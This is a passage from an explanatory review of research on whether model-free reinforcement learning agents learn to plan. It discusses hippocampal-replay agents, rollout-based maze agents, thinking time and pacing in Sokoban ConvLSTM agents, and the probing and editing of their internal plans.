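Unlike Jude and Hennig, other researchers have built the pause into training. Their agents learn to act by model-free methods, but the researchers also supply a predictor of the environment and feed its output to the network that chooses actions. Experiments with these agents can show whether simulation improves a learned policy and what the simulation has to contain, but they cannot show that reward alone would have produced the simulation.

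### A channel that opens at reward

In *Brain-like replay naturally emerges in reinforcement learning agents*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) built an agent from two recurrent networks. The predictor represents the hippocampus, and the decision module represents the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and choice. They first trained the predictor on random walks through a 5 × 5 arena, where it learned to output the agent's next location, the next reward and the rewards of the last ten steps. They then froze the predictor's weights and trained the decision module with PPO to collect reward.

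While the agent moves, both networks receive the observation, the last action and the last reward, and they do not communicate. When the agent receives a reward, this input stops for a few steps and a two-way channel opens. The hidden state θ of the decision module therefore has two update rules:

moving: θₜ = f(W θₜ₋₁ + U [oₜ, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁])

pausing: θₜ = f(W θₜ₋₁ + C hₜ₋₁)

Here h is the predictor's hidden state, and W, U and C are learned weights. PPO trained the channel along with the decision module, so reward could shape how the decision module used the predictor's messages.

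The test copied an experiment with rodents. From the start S, the agent had to visit a checkpoint C1 for a reward of 0.5 and then a goal G for a reward of 1. Going straight to G earned no reward. The researchers then moved the small reward to a second checkpoint, C2. At first the animals kept going from S to C1 to G, found no reward, and only then visited C2 and returned to G. Later they took the shortcut from S to C2. The agent also found the new route. Its weights were fixed by then, so it could adapt only through its hidden states.

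During each pause, the predictor's output location moved through the arena, and successive locations were adjacent more often than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues call these sequences replay. After the reward moved, replay of the stretch from C2 to G rose and then fell, while replay of the shortcut increased. The animals' brain activity had shown both trends, and the animals' replay of the shortcut increased before they began to use it.

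The continuous paths are not surprising in themselves, because the predictor had learned from random walks which squares adjoin. Like the single network paused at a junction, it may simply have kept predicting when its input stopped. This agent adds a test of whether the sequences matter.

### What the decision module needs from the replay

The researchers interfered with the channel in several ways.

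| Change to the channel | Effect |
|---|---|
| Noise or zeros in place of the predictor's messages | less reward |
| Noise or zeros in place of the decision module's messages | no loss |
| One message instead of several, with the decision module retrained | more steps to find the moved reward |
| Noise in place of some of the predictor's messages | worse performance the more messages they replaced |
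| The predictor's messages in shuffled order | slightly worse performance |

The first result shows that the agent uses what the predictor sends, and this kind of evidence was missing for the paused network at the junction. The second result limits how the agent could be using it. A planner that tests candidate routes has to send its simulator the route to try, but here the predictor did just as well without any request from the decision module.

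The shuffling result is evidence against the idea that the replay rehearses a path. In a rehearsal, the order of the squares specifies the route, so a decision module that followed this route should do much worse when the squares from S to C2 arrive in a random order. Wang and colleagues suggest that the messages may work as independent packages of information.

A running total would behave this way. Suppose four messages add 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to the decision module's evidence that the checkpoint is now at C2. The total is 1.0 in any order, and it falls if any messages are missing. A decoder could predict the reward's location accurately from the messages. The decision module might therefore only need to learn where the reward is, which is closer to remembering a cue than to planning.

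However, the researchers shuffled only the delivery of the messages. The predictor may still have to step through the squares to produce the messages.

### Stop and scan

To see how the agent's values changed, the researchers stopped the clock after a replay, let the agent wander at random for 100 steps, and recorded the decision module's value estimate at each location. Before the checkpoint moved, the high values lay along the route through C1. Over repeated visits to C2, they shifted to the route through C2. The researchers also applied a filter that counts values around C2 positively and values around C1 negatively, and its output went from negative to positive.

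These "stop and scan" maps show that the agent revalued whole stretches of the arena without changing its weights. A belief that the checkpoint is now at C2, combined with learned habits, would produce the same maps, as it did for the latent-state agent in the two-step task. The scan also gives the network 100 steps of new observations, so the maps don't reflect the replay alone. Maps made with the channel blocked would show how much of the shift came from replay and how much from finding the reward at C2.

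Despite the model-free training of its decision module, Wang and colleagues themselves class the agent as model-based.

### An agent that can spend time on rollouts

The agent in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) decides for itself when to pause, whereas the designers of Wang's agent made that decision. It is a GRU with 100 units that moves through a 4 × 4 maze whose opposite edges connect. Each episode lasts 20 simulated seconds and has new walls and a new hidden goal. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives a reward and reappears on a random square, from which it can return to the goal for more reward.

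A move takes 0.4 seconds. The agent can also spend 0.12 seconds on a rollout, an imagined run through the maze, which works as follows:

1. A predictor attached to the network picks the most likely location of the goal.
2. A copy of the hidden state is used to sample a move from the agent's own policy, and the predictor gives the square it leads to.
3. The program constructs the input that the agent would receive on that square, and the copy is updated and used to sample the next move.
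4. The rollout stops after eight moves, or earlier if it reaches the predicted goal.
5. The agent resumes from its real location and original hidden state. Its next input includes the list of imagined moves and one bit for whether they reached the goal.

The researchers trained the policy with an actor-critic method and added a loss for predicting the next location and the goal. They treated rollouts as part of the environment and sent no gradients through them. The agent could therefore learn from reward when to request a rollout and how to use the result, but nothing directly trained the imagined moves to be informative.

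Training covered about 3% of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of walls and goal, so most test mazes were new to the agent.

### How a rollout changes the next move

To measure the effect of a rollout, Jensen and colleagues stopped the agent just after it first found the goal and reappeared elsewhere. They sampled rollouts from the same hidden state until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not, and compared their effects. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. The maze, location and hidden state were identical, so the difference must have come from the content of the rollout.

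They compare this with a step of policy-gradient learning that changes the hidden state instead of the weights:

Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇ₕ log P(τ)

Here τ is the imagined sequence, P(τ) is its probability under the current policy, R measures how good its outcome was, and b is a baseline. For example, suppose h is a single number, the log-odds of going left. At h = 0, the agent goes left with probability 0.5, and the gradient for "left" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With b = 0.5 and a step size of 2, a successful rollout to the left (R = 1) raises h by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability of going left to 0.62, while a failed one (R = 0) lowers that probability to 0.38. The agent then samples its next rollout from the changed policy, so it is more likely to imagine a good route.

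The more rollouts the researchers forced the agent to run before it moved, the fewer moves it needed to reach the goal, up to at least 15 rollouts. The improvement was much smaller when they set the feedback to zero but let the network run for the same number of extra steps. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the rollouts rather than the extra computation, which is all that a Sokoban agent gains from a pause.

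This agent meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, because it forms sequences of actions, predicts where they lead and changes its behaviour accordingly. It is less clear whether the agent searches. It generates several partial plans, but Jensen and colleagues expect that it mainly improves one policy step by step, and they did not test whether it can remember several rollouts and choose among them.

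### When the agent thinks, compared with people and rats

After training, about 30% of the agent's steps were rollouts. The agent used them more at the start of a trial and when it was far from the goal. It earned less reward when rollouts were forbidden or when the same number were moved to random times, so it had learned when they were worth the time.

The researchers gave the same task to 94 people. They estimated thinking time by allowing for each person's ordinary response delay, measured in episodes that displayed the best path. People also thought longer at the start of a trial and far from the goal. When the agent followed a person's moves, its probability of starting a rollout correlated with that person's thinking time at 0.186 on average. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.272. After controlling for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070, which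 corresponds to about half a percent of the remaining variation. The agent matches the broad pattern of when people think longer, but it explains little about their thinking time on individual decisions.

Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from three rats that alternated between a fixed "home" location and changing "away" locations. Before trips home, the rats' hippocampal replays crossed walls less often than chance and passed through the goal more often. A rat's next move matched the first replayed move 62% of the time if the replay reached the goal, and 40% if it did not. Before trips to an unknown away location, there was no significant difference.

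These figures do not show that replay influenced the choice, because a rat that already intends to take the right path might both replay it and follow it. No one can restart a rat from the same brain state with a different replay, as the researchers did with the agent. For rats, they instead compared successive replays within one pause and found that later ones were more likely to reach the goal. This fits the idea that each replay improves the next. The same pattern could also arise if rats tend to stop replaying after a success, although an enforced delay before the next reward makes that explanation less likely.

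### Does the task require simulation?

Forbidding rollouts in a trained agent shows that this agent relies on them, but a different agent might have learned to do without them. *Stress-testing rollout-based planning* (Ansari, 2026), a student's laboratory report, tested this by training a second agent with no rollouts and no predictive loss. On new mazes of the kind used in training, both agents collected about seven rewards per episode.

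The agents with and without rollouts differed on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Ansari varied the number of shortcuts, which are extra openings in a maze that otherwise has only one path between any two squares. Among agents trained without shortcuts, the one with rollouts did better in mazes with up to three shortcuts but worse in mazes with five to twelve. The accuracy of its next-location predictions fell from nearly 100% to about 70% in the most open mazes. In roughly 90% of these errors, the model predicted that the agent would stay put when it moved, as if there were still a wall in the way.

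Simulation can therefore help a policy in situations it has not fully mastered, as long as the model still works there. Consistent with this, Jensen and colleagues found that smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones, and that networks of all sizes used more early in training. Ansari's agent instead used few rollouts at first, when its model was poor, and more once the model had improved. However, the comparison between Ansari's two agents does not isolate the effect of the rollouts, because the predictive loss alone can change what a network learns, as Fang and Stachenfeld found.

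The equal scores on familiar mazes also bear on whether simulation would emerge unaided. If a recurrent network can earn the same reward without rollouts, training it on reward does little to favor them. Ansari did not examine how the second agent chose its moves, so that agent may have used some form of look-ahead within its ordinary recurrent steps.

### Choosing what to simulate

Jensen and colleagues' agent decides when to simulate, but the rollout always follows its current policy. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) used policy gradients to train a recurrent agent that could also choose what to simulate. For a small penalty, it could query a fixed "information generator" about a particular state.

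In one task, the agent had to find a rewarding path through a branching graph. Each query returned the reward at one state and its links to neighbouring states. The agent tended to extend the paths with the highest total reward so far. When a query revealed a positive reward, the agent became more likely to choose that state and the one leading to it. This is close to Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search, since the agent explores several partial paths, evaluates them and acts on the result.

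But the designers had narrowed the agent's options by separating planning from acting. They also did not let it query a state before the one leading to it, which forced it to plan forwards. In another task, on a loop of nine states, 97% of the agent's queries went to the next state along the loop. The researchers had withheld the rules for reward and stopping in this task because the network could otherwise have memorised the answers. These agents learned from reward to use a simulator well, in tasks where they could hardly succeed without one.

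### Future positions without a simulator

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, trained recurrent networks with no rollouts and no predictive loss. The networks had to make six moves in a 4 × 4 maze where every square had a different random reward at every time step. They received the full reward schedule during a planning period, then had to move without further access to it.

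Linear decoders could read the agent's future locations from the trained network, even when the agent was on a square left out of the decoders' training. Separate groups of directions in the network's activity simultaneously represented the location one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. The network had a transition model in its weights, since the effective connections between consecutive groups matched the layout of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes.

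The researchers then tested a maze with two good routes, and the network represented the slightly better one. When they strongly stimulated the activity for a single square on the other route, the network switched to representing that entire route, then switched back when the stimulation stopped. This is harder to explain as flipping a remembered cue, because the network filled in steps the researchers had not stimulated. A search for sweeps would have missed this plan, since the network represents all the steps at once.

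These networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, though, using a training signal that gave the best moves at every step. Networks trained in the same way on simpler tasks, with a single fixed or moving goal, did not reliably develop such a representation. So a recurrent network can learn to form a plan without a supplied simulator when the task requires planning and the training signal gives the best moves. A network trained on reward alone would have to discover both the good moves and a way to compute them.

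## The Sokoban agent's behaviour: extra thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent from reward alone, without a simulator, a predictive loss or examples of good moves. It still solved nearly every puzzle in its main test set, and it solved more of the difficult ones when the researchers gave it extra thinking time before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained the same kind of agent and found that it sometimes gave itself extra thinking time by walking back and forth before it touched a box.

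### A puzzle with fatal mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets by stepping into them. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level can no longer be won unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes may not matter until many moves later, such as leaving a box on a target where it blocks the only way to another target. Bush and colleagues note that the game is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level without the computing time growing very rapidly as the boards get larger.

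*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued that these irreversible moves force human players to plan, and that internal simulation should also help artificial agents. Its model-free agents solved less than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training.

Guez and colleagues released Boxoban, a large collection of levels that each have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area surrounded by walls. The "unfiltered" set has 900,000 training levels straight from a random generator. The "medium" set has only levels that a small agent failed in ten attempts with its memory erased at every step. The "hard" set has 3,332 levels that a stronger agent with a working memory also failed ten times. Most of the results on thinking time come from the medium levels, which may include unusually many puzzles where it helps to carry a computation from one step to the next.

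In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the agent receives −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 moves without pushing any box off a target therefore gives 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 before discounting. Episodes last at most 120 steps. Guez and colleagues list a smaller step penalty of 0.01.

### A memory laid out like the board

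The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is arranged as a grid. Each square of the board has its own 32 entries in the cell state, and the gates for that square depend on activity at the square and its eight neighbours. The weights are the same for every square.

DRC(3,3) stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack for three ticks per time step. If iₜ is the processed image of the board and f is one pass through the three layers, then

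hₜ = f(f(f(hₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

Every layer receives iₜ at every tick, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence before each move. Since each layer passes information one square further, a signal can travel nine squares in one time step, enough to cross the board in a straight line but not always to follow a winding corridor. The network also sends averages and maximums over the whole board to every square. After the last tick, an ordinary layer of 256 units combines all the squares, and the network computes its policy and value estimate from the result.

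Nothing in this design encodes the rules of Sokoban. It does suit a game in which each move affects only neighbouring squares.

### The original case for planning

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other agents on unfiltered levels that none of them had trained on. Three of the other agents had built-in planning mechanisms.

| Agent | Built-in planning machinery | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
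|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, the imagination-augmented agent | runs a learned model forward | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value Iteration Network | layers that imitate a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

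The DRC's high score on these levels is weak evidence of planning, because the plain convolutional network, which has no memory, beat every agent with built-in planning. The DRC's faster learning sets it apart more clearly. *Thinker* (2023), which introduced an agent that plans with a learned model, reported a similar lead early in training. After 50 million frames, the new agent solved 95% of levels and the DRC 93%, while no other agent in the comparison, including MuZero, solved more than 45%.

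Explicit search still did better on the hard levels when it had much more time. A DRC with nine layers and one tick solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search that used a small DRC to suggest moves solved 94%, but took ten hours.

To test generalization, Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels. The share of levels solved was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels for DRC(3,3), and 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. They also tested agents on levels with seven boxes after training them on levels with four. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points, DRC(1,1) lost 18.5, and the reported loss for I2A was 34. A larger network has more room to memorise levels, so DRC(3,3)'s smaller losses suggest that it learned a more general method. The results don't show whether that method was planning or a better set of rules of thumb.

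In the last test, the researchers gave the agent extra computation at the start of each episode by replacing its first moves with up to ten no-ops, actions that do nothing. The DRC networks then solved about 5% more medium levels. The LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve, so recurrence alone does not guarantee a benefit from extra time.

### What six thinking steps change

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones, compared with 97.9% and 59.4% for a ResNet with more than twice as many parameters. They then gave the DRC thinking steps before its first move. Six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 points, but the rate dropped slightly beyond sixteen steps.

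Levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, add that with extra time the agent placed the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier. Because the comparison covers only these levels, it describes how the agent failed them rather than how it usually plays.

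In one of these levels, the agent without thinking steps first nudged box C to the right, then pushed box A towards its target, which cut off box B. With six thinking steps, it took A to its target first, which left room for B and then C. In another level, it solved the puzzle either way but wandered less at the start when given thinking steps. In a third, thinking led it to a slower solution.

If the DRC were running a standard search, levels that require more searching should also take it more thinking steps. To test this, the researchers solved the levels with A\*, an algorithm that explores the most promising sequences of moves first, and counted the positions it examined. That count was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. The DRC may be searching with different rules of thumb, or not searching at all.

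The benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was learning when to think, so forcing it to think would help less.

### Pacing before the first push

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop without moving a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues called these loops cycles and found 13,702 of them on the medium levels, after merging any that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps of an episode.

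They then used a probe to decode the agent's planned box pushes and scored them against the pushes it later made. They paired each step in a cycle with a non-cycle step at the same point in another episode. On the hard levels, they found the following.

| | Cycles | Matched steps outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
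| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during pacing. But a poor plan also has more room to improve. Plans at the start of cycles were 49 points short of a perfect score, and the others were 32 points short. If every plan closed the same fraction of its gap per step, those in cycles would improve by 0.60 × 49 / 32 ≈ 0.92 points, almost exactly the observed figure. So the faster improvement doesn't show that pacing makes the computation itself more effective. Pacing could still help by delaying the first push while the computation continues.

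The next experiments tested whether thinking time could replace the pacing. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In DRC(1,1), which also paces, extra thinking removed about 60%. The researchers also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. On at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more. The cycles apparently helped the agent by giving it time to think, since it didn't need the movement.

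These results are also compatible with indecision. On a level the researchers built with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps right, came back and went left. That fits their definition of a cycle, but it looks more like a change of mind than a deliberate pause. Forced thinking would remove this kind of cycle too, because the agent would settle on a route before it moved.

Training new agents gave better evidence that pausing is deliberate. The original agent could not stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues added a no-op to the available actions and trained new agents for 800 million steps. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. The agents used the no-op more often when its penalty was smaller. The total number of steps in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The agents had therefore replaced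 some of their pacing with standing still, which is hard to explain as wavering between two routes.

The solve rate fell from 70% to 60% in this experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the drop is twice the gain from six thinking steps. They also think a small fraction of cycles are accidental.

### When a pause pays

Training changes the agent only through reward, and pausing earns no reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* analyses this problem by adding "thought actions" to the usual model of reinforcement learning. A thought action earns no reward and doesn't affect the environment, but it changes the agent's thought state τ, which affects what the agent does next.

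The best possible policy never takes a thought action. If it thought for k steps and then acted, its return would shrink by a factor of γᵏ, and it could do better by taking the same action at once. Thinking can therefore pay only while the agent's immediate choices are imperfect. When learning improves a policy, it replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

γ V(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

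where τ′ is the thought state that follows. In other words, the agent must already act better after the thought, by enough to make up for the delay. In a small example with ten squares in a row, the agent starts with a bad policy in one thought state and a good one in another. It first learns to switch thought states before moving. As the bad policy improves, it switches less often, and in the end it never does.

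The Sokoban agent's hidden state changes at every time step, whether it paces or pushes, so it does not need separate thought actions. To gain thinking time, it only has to delay the irreversible push. Early in training, its moves are partly random, so it sometimes steps back and forth by chance. If its plan has improved by the time it pushes a box, the return tends to exceed the critic's estimate, and the actor-critic update makes the pacing more likely.

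We can work out roughly how much a pause must help. Suppose the agent can solve a level in 30 moves, the median for the unfiltered training levels, and ignore the rewards for individual boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues used γ = 0.97, so a solution is worth

10 × 0.97²⁹ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97²⁹) ≈ 4.1 − 2.0 = 2.1

A failure brings only step costs until the time limit, which come to −3.2. If the agent paces for four steps first, a solution is worth 1.5 and a failure is still worth −3.2. The pause therefore pays only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than

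(2.1 + 3.2) / (1.5 + 3.2) ≈ 1.13

For a four-step pause to be worthwhile, an agent with a 70% chance of solving the level would need to raise that chance to 79%. If the chance were already 90%, the pause could never be worthwhile. The threshold comes mostly from the discount, so it is about the same with the lower step cost that Guez and colleagues list.

For a six-step pause the factor is 1.20, so the success rate on medium levels would have to rise from 76.6% to 92%. The measured gain is only 4.7 points. Forced thinking steps improve the score because they carry no penalty, but an agent penalised for six of them on every medium level would probably lose reward overall. Reward should therefore favour pausing only on levels where it helps a lot, and the low plan scores at the start of cycles are consistent with this.

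Salla and Stepputtis (2026) proved in *Learning When to Think* that an agent that adapts its computation to the state can do better than any schedule that ignores the state and uses the same average number of steps. For example, suppose 10% of states need eight steps of computation and the rest need one. An agent that can tell them apart always acts well, using 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.7 steps on average. They also trained policies to choose when to stop computing. On twelve tasks, these policies beat the best fixed number of steps on seven and fell short on four. On two of those four, a policy that always took a single step did best.

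The analysis of thought actions assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think only to postpone a penalty. Sokoban breaks this assumption by penalizing every step, but pacing cannot postpone that penalty, because each paced step incurs the same penalty as any other. If no-ops carry a smaller penalty, however, standing still becomes the least penalized way to wait out a level the agent expects to lose. If that had been the main reason for the no-ops in the retraining experiment, total idling should have risen as their penalty shrank, and it did not. However, the researchers excluded cycles after the last box that the agent placed, which is where most of this waiting would occur.

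*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* suggests that thinking may depend on earlier training on many tasks, which gives the agent abilities to activate. The Sokoban agent had no such pre-training, although its 900,000 levels are varied. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved that extra computation can be valuable even without such training or abilities. For some tasks, policies with more computing time do arbitrarily better than any policy with less. If nine layers of processing are not enough to find the right push on some boards, the choices the agent makes without pausing will stay imperfect however long it trains, so pausing can remain useful.

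### Heuristics can also improve with time

All these results could come from an agent that doesn't plan. For example, a network could mark every square from which a single box can still reach a target, starting with the targets and adding neighbouring squares with each round of computation. The map would miss some safe squares until it was finished, and then it would show which pushes ruin a level. The agent would therefore do better with more time and benefit from delaying its first push, even though the map contains no sequence of moves.

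Ghugare and colleagues found that such benefits are common. They trained recurrent policies on 31 tasks, including box puzzles, a light-switch puzzle and simulated robot control, and varied how many times the network repeated its computation before each action. More repetitions usually improved performance, often up to about five repetitions. The gains were large on tasks requiring long sequences of actions and small on some navigation tasks. Few people would conclude from these gains alone that all of the policies had learned to plan.

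The simplest heuristics don't explain everything the Sokoban agent does. A map of safe squares for a single box would not show that moving box A first leaves room for box B, yet extra thinking time corrected mistakes about which box to move first. Success with seven boxes also suggests that the agent didn't rely on patterns specific to four boxes. Ghugare and colleagues proved that, on some tasks, policies with too little computing time can match the best policy on the training problems but fail on longer ones, while policies with more time succeed on both.

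But the DRC's method also fails on longer problems. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers so that it could play on larger boards, and built levels where it had to push boxes through a long zigzag of corridors. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 × 15. On larger ones it pushed the boxes through some of the corridors but never found the whole route, no matter how many thinking steps it had. An exhaustive search would eventually have found it. The failure is easier to reconcile with the idea that the network builds a single route piece by piece, since such a process could go wrong over a long distance.

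## The Sokoban agent's plans: reading them out and changing them

A Sokoban agent's behaviour can only suggest that it plans, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in its cell state. From this state, they decoded where the agent would walk and where it would push each box. They then edited the state to see whether the agent would change course. In most of their test levels it did, and it followed the new route to the end even though the edit had specified only the first square.

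They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the unfiltered set. This agent receives the board as symbols, one of seven for each square (a wall, a box, a box on a target and so on). After training, it always takes its most probable action.

### Two labels for every square

Because the network's memory has the same layout as the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plans square by square, using two concepts. The agent's approach direction is the direction from which the agent next enters a square. The box push direction is the direction in which a box next leaves it. Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Researchers can assign the labels only after the episode ends, because the labels depend on the agent's later moves.

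The example board has nine squares surrounded by walls. The agent pushes the box right, steps down, steps right, and pushes the box up onto the target. In the table, arrows give the direction of movement, so → means that the agent enters a square from the left, or that a box leaves it to the right. A dash means that the agent never enters the square, or that a box never leaves it.

| Row | Board at the start | Agent labels | Box labels |
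|---|---|---|---|
| Top | floor, floor, target | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| Middle | agent, box, floor | –, →, ↑ | –, →, ↑ |
| Bottom | floor, floor, floor | –, ↓, → | –, –, – |

The box labels outline the solution, and the agent labels add the walk around the box. After the first push, both labels on the central square change to "never", because the agent won't enter that square again and no box will leave it.

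These maps do not show when the agent will reach each square. If the agent will cross a square twice, its label shows only the next crossing, and where two paths meet, the map may not show which one the agent takes first. The network also does not seem to keep a separate, ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The maze networks of Jensen, Doohan and colleagues were instead organised by the number of steps ahead.

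### Reading out the labels

A probe for one square receives the 32 entries of a layer's cell state at that square, after the last tick of the time step. A probe for a 3 × 3 patch receives nine times as many inputs, so it has 1,440 weights instead of 160. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The observation baseline used the raw symbols. Averaging the published F1 scores for the five labels gives these macro F1 scores:

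| Probe input | Agent, one square | Agent, 3 × 3 | Box, one square | Box, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 80% | 88% | 87% | 94% |
| Layer 2 | 86% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Layer 3 | 85% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Raw board | 23% | 46% | 25% | 52% |

The larger patch adds 1 to 8 points for the cell state, so most of the information about a square is stored at that square. Probes that had to predict whether the agent or a box would cross a square, but not in which direction, scored only slightly higher. The network therefore also represents the directions.

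The single-square baseline is very weak. One raw square holds one of seven symbols, so a linear probe can learn only a fixed answer for each symbol. The probe predicted "never" for almost every square and "right" for the rest. The cell state at the same square also holds information from the rest of the board, which accounts for part of the gap in the table.

Chung and colleagues found only a moderate benefit from the DRC's hidden state, but they compared it with a much stronger baseline, a convolutional network followed by a transformer that could use information from the whole board. Their predictors also had to predict the next five actions correctly and in order, which is hard to do from a plan organized by board location. Their DRC had trained for only 25 million steps.

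The researchers also predicted the agent by training a model of the game, running the agent forward inside it, and giving the simulated moves to the predictor. With an accurate model, this worked better than giving the predictor the plans of agents that plan explicitly. When the researchers made the model worse, accuracy usually dropped more with the simulated moves than with the explicit plans. In a deterministic game, simulating the agent is close to letting it play, so the success of this method is not evidence of what the agent represents.

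### How the plans take shape

The macro F1 score of the decoded plans rose in all three layers over the 15 extra ticks that Bush and colleagues gave the agent. This score compares the decoded plan with what the agent later did, so it measures how far the plan has settled. A bad plan would score 100% if the agent followed it.

A set of hand-built levels connects the settling to success. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance and a target on the entrance square. One box is next to that target, and another is at the far end of the corridor, beside its own target. The agent makes the level unsolvable if it starts with the obvious move, pushing the near box onto the near target, because that box then blocks the corridor. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and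 three thinking steps, respectively.

Each extra step of thinking let the agent handle corridors about four squares longer. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, the agent's intended path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way. A signal can travel nine squares per step through the network's layers, well over four, so the delay does not look like just the time a signal takes to travel the corridor.

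In other hand-built levels, the plans for the boxes form tick by tick, and Bush and colleagues describe several patterns. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target until the pieces meet. Several routes can grow during the same tick. Routes also change. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route. In another level, the plan initially routed two boxes to the same target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. The lower box's route then changed to lead to a different target.

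Bush and colleagues describe this as a learned form of parallel, bidirectional search. Such a search would suit Sokoban, where boxes and targets are natural starting points. But they base the description on five examples of each pattern and did not count how often each occurs. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their own agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target until time ran out, so the network does not always resolve such conflicts.

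Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, and repairing a single route does not meet their definition. To look for evidence that their network chose among several plans, they trained probes to predict the critic's value estimate. Probes on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the estimate's variance. But these probes may only have counted the squares the agent was going to cross, a number that nearly determines the value. The researchers found no separate values for competing plans.

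The networks also formed plans on boards unlike any in training, including boards with five or six boxes and boards without an agent. On some of the boards without an agent, the plan later faded, and nobody has explained why.

Changing the board mid-episode was more informative. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took the shortcut in three examples and kept its old route in two. A network that recomputed its route from each new board should adjust to both kinds of change. The two failures suggest that this network keeps a finished route in its hidden state and changes it mainly when something blocks the way.

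### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan by adding a single-square probe's weight vector for the desired label to the cell state at a chosen square. They built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first type, the agent has to walk along one of the routes to reach the boxes and targets. At every time step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to each square of the short route. They also added the vector for an arrow to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. In the second type, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target along either route. Here the researchers made the same edits with the vectors for box pushes.

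The researchers rotated and reflected 25 designs of each type to make 200 levels. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated everything with random vectors of about the same length. The figures are averages over five probes, and ± marks one standard deviation.

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
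|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

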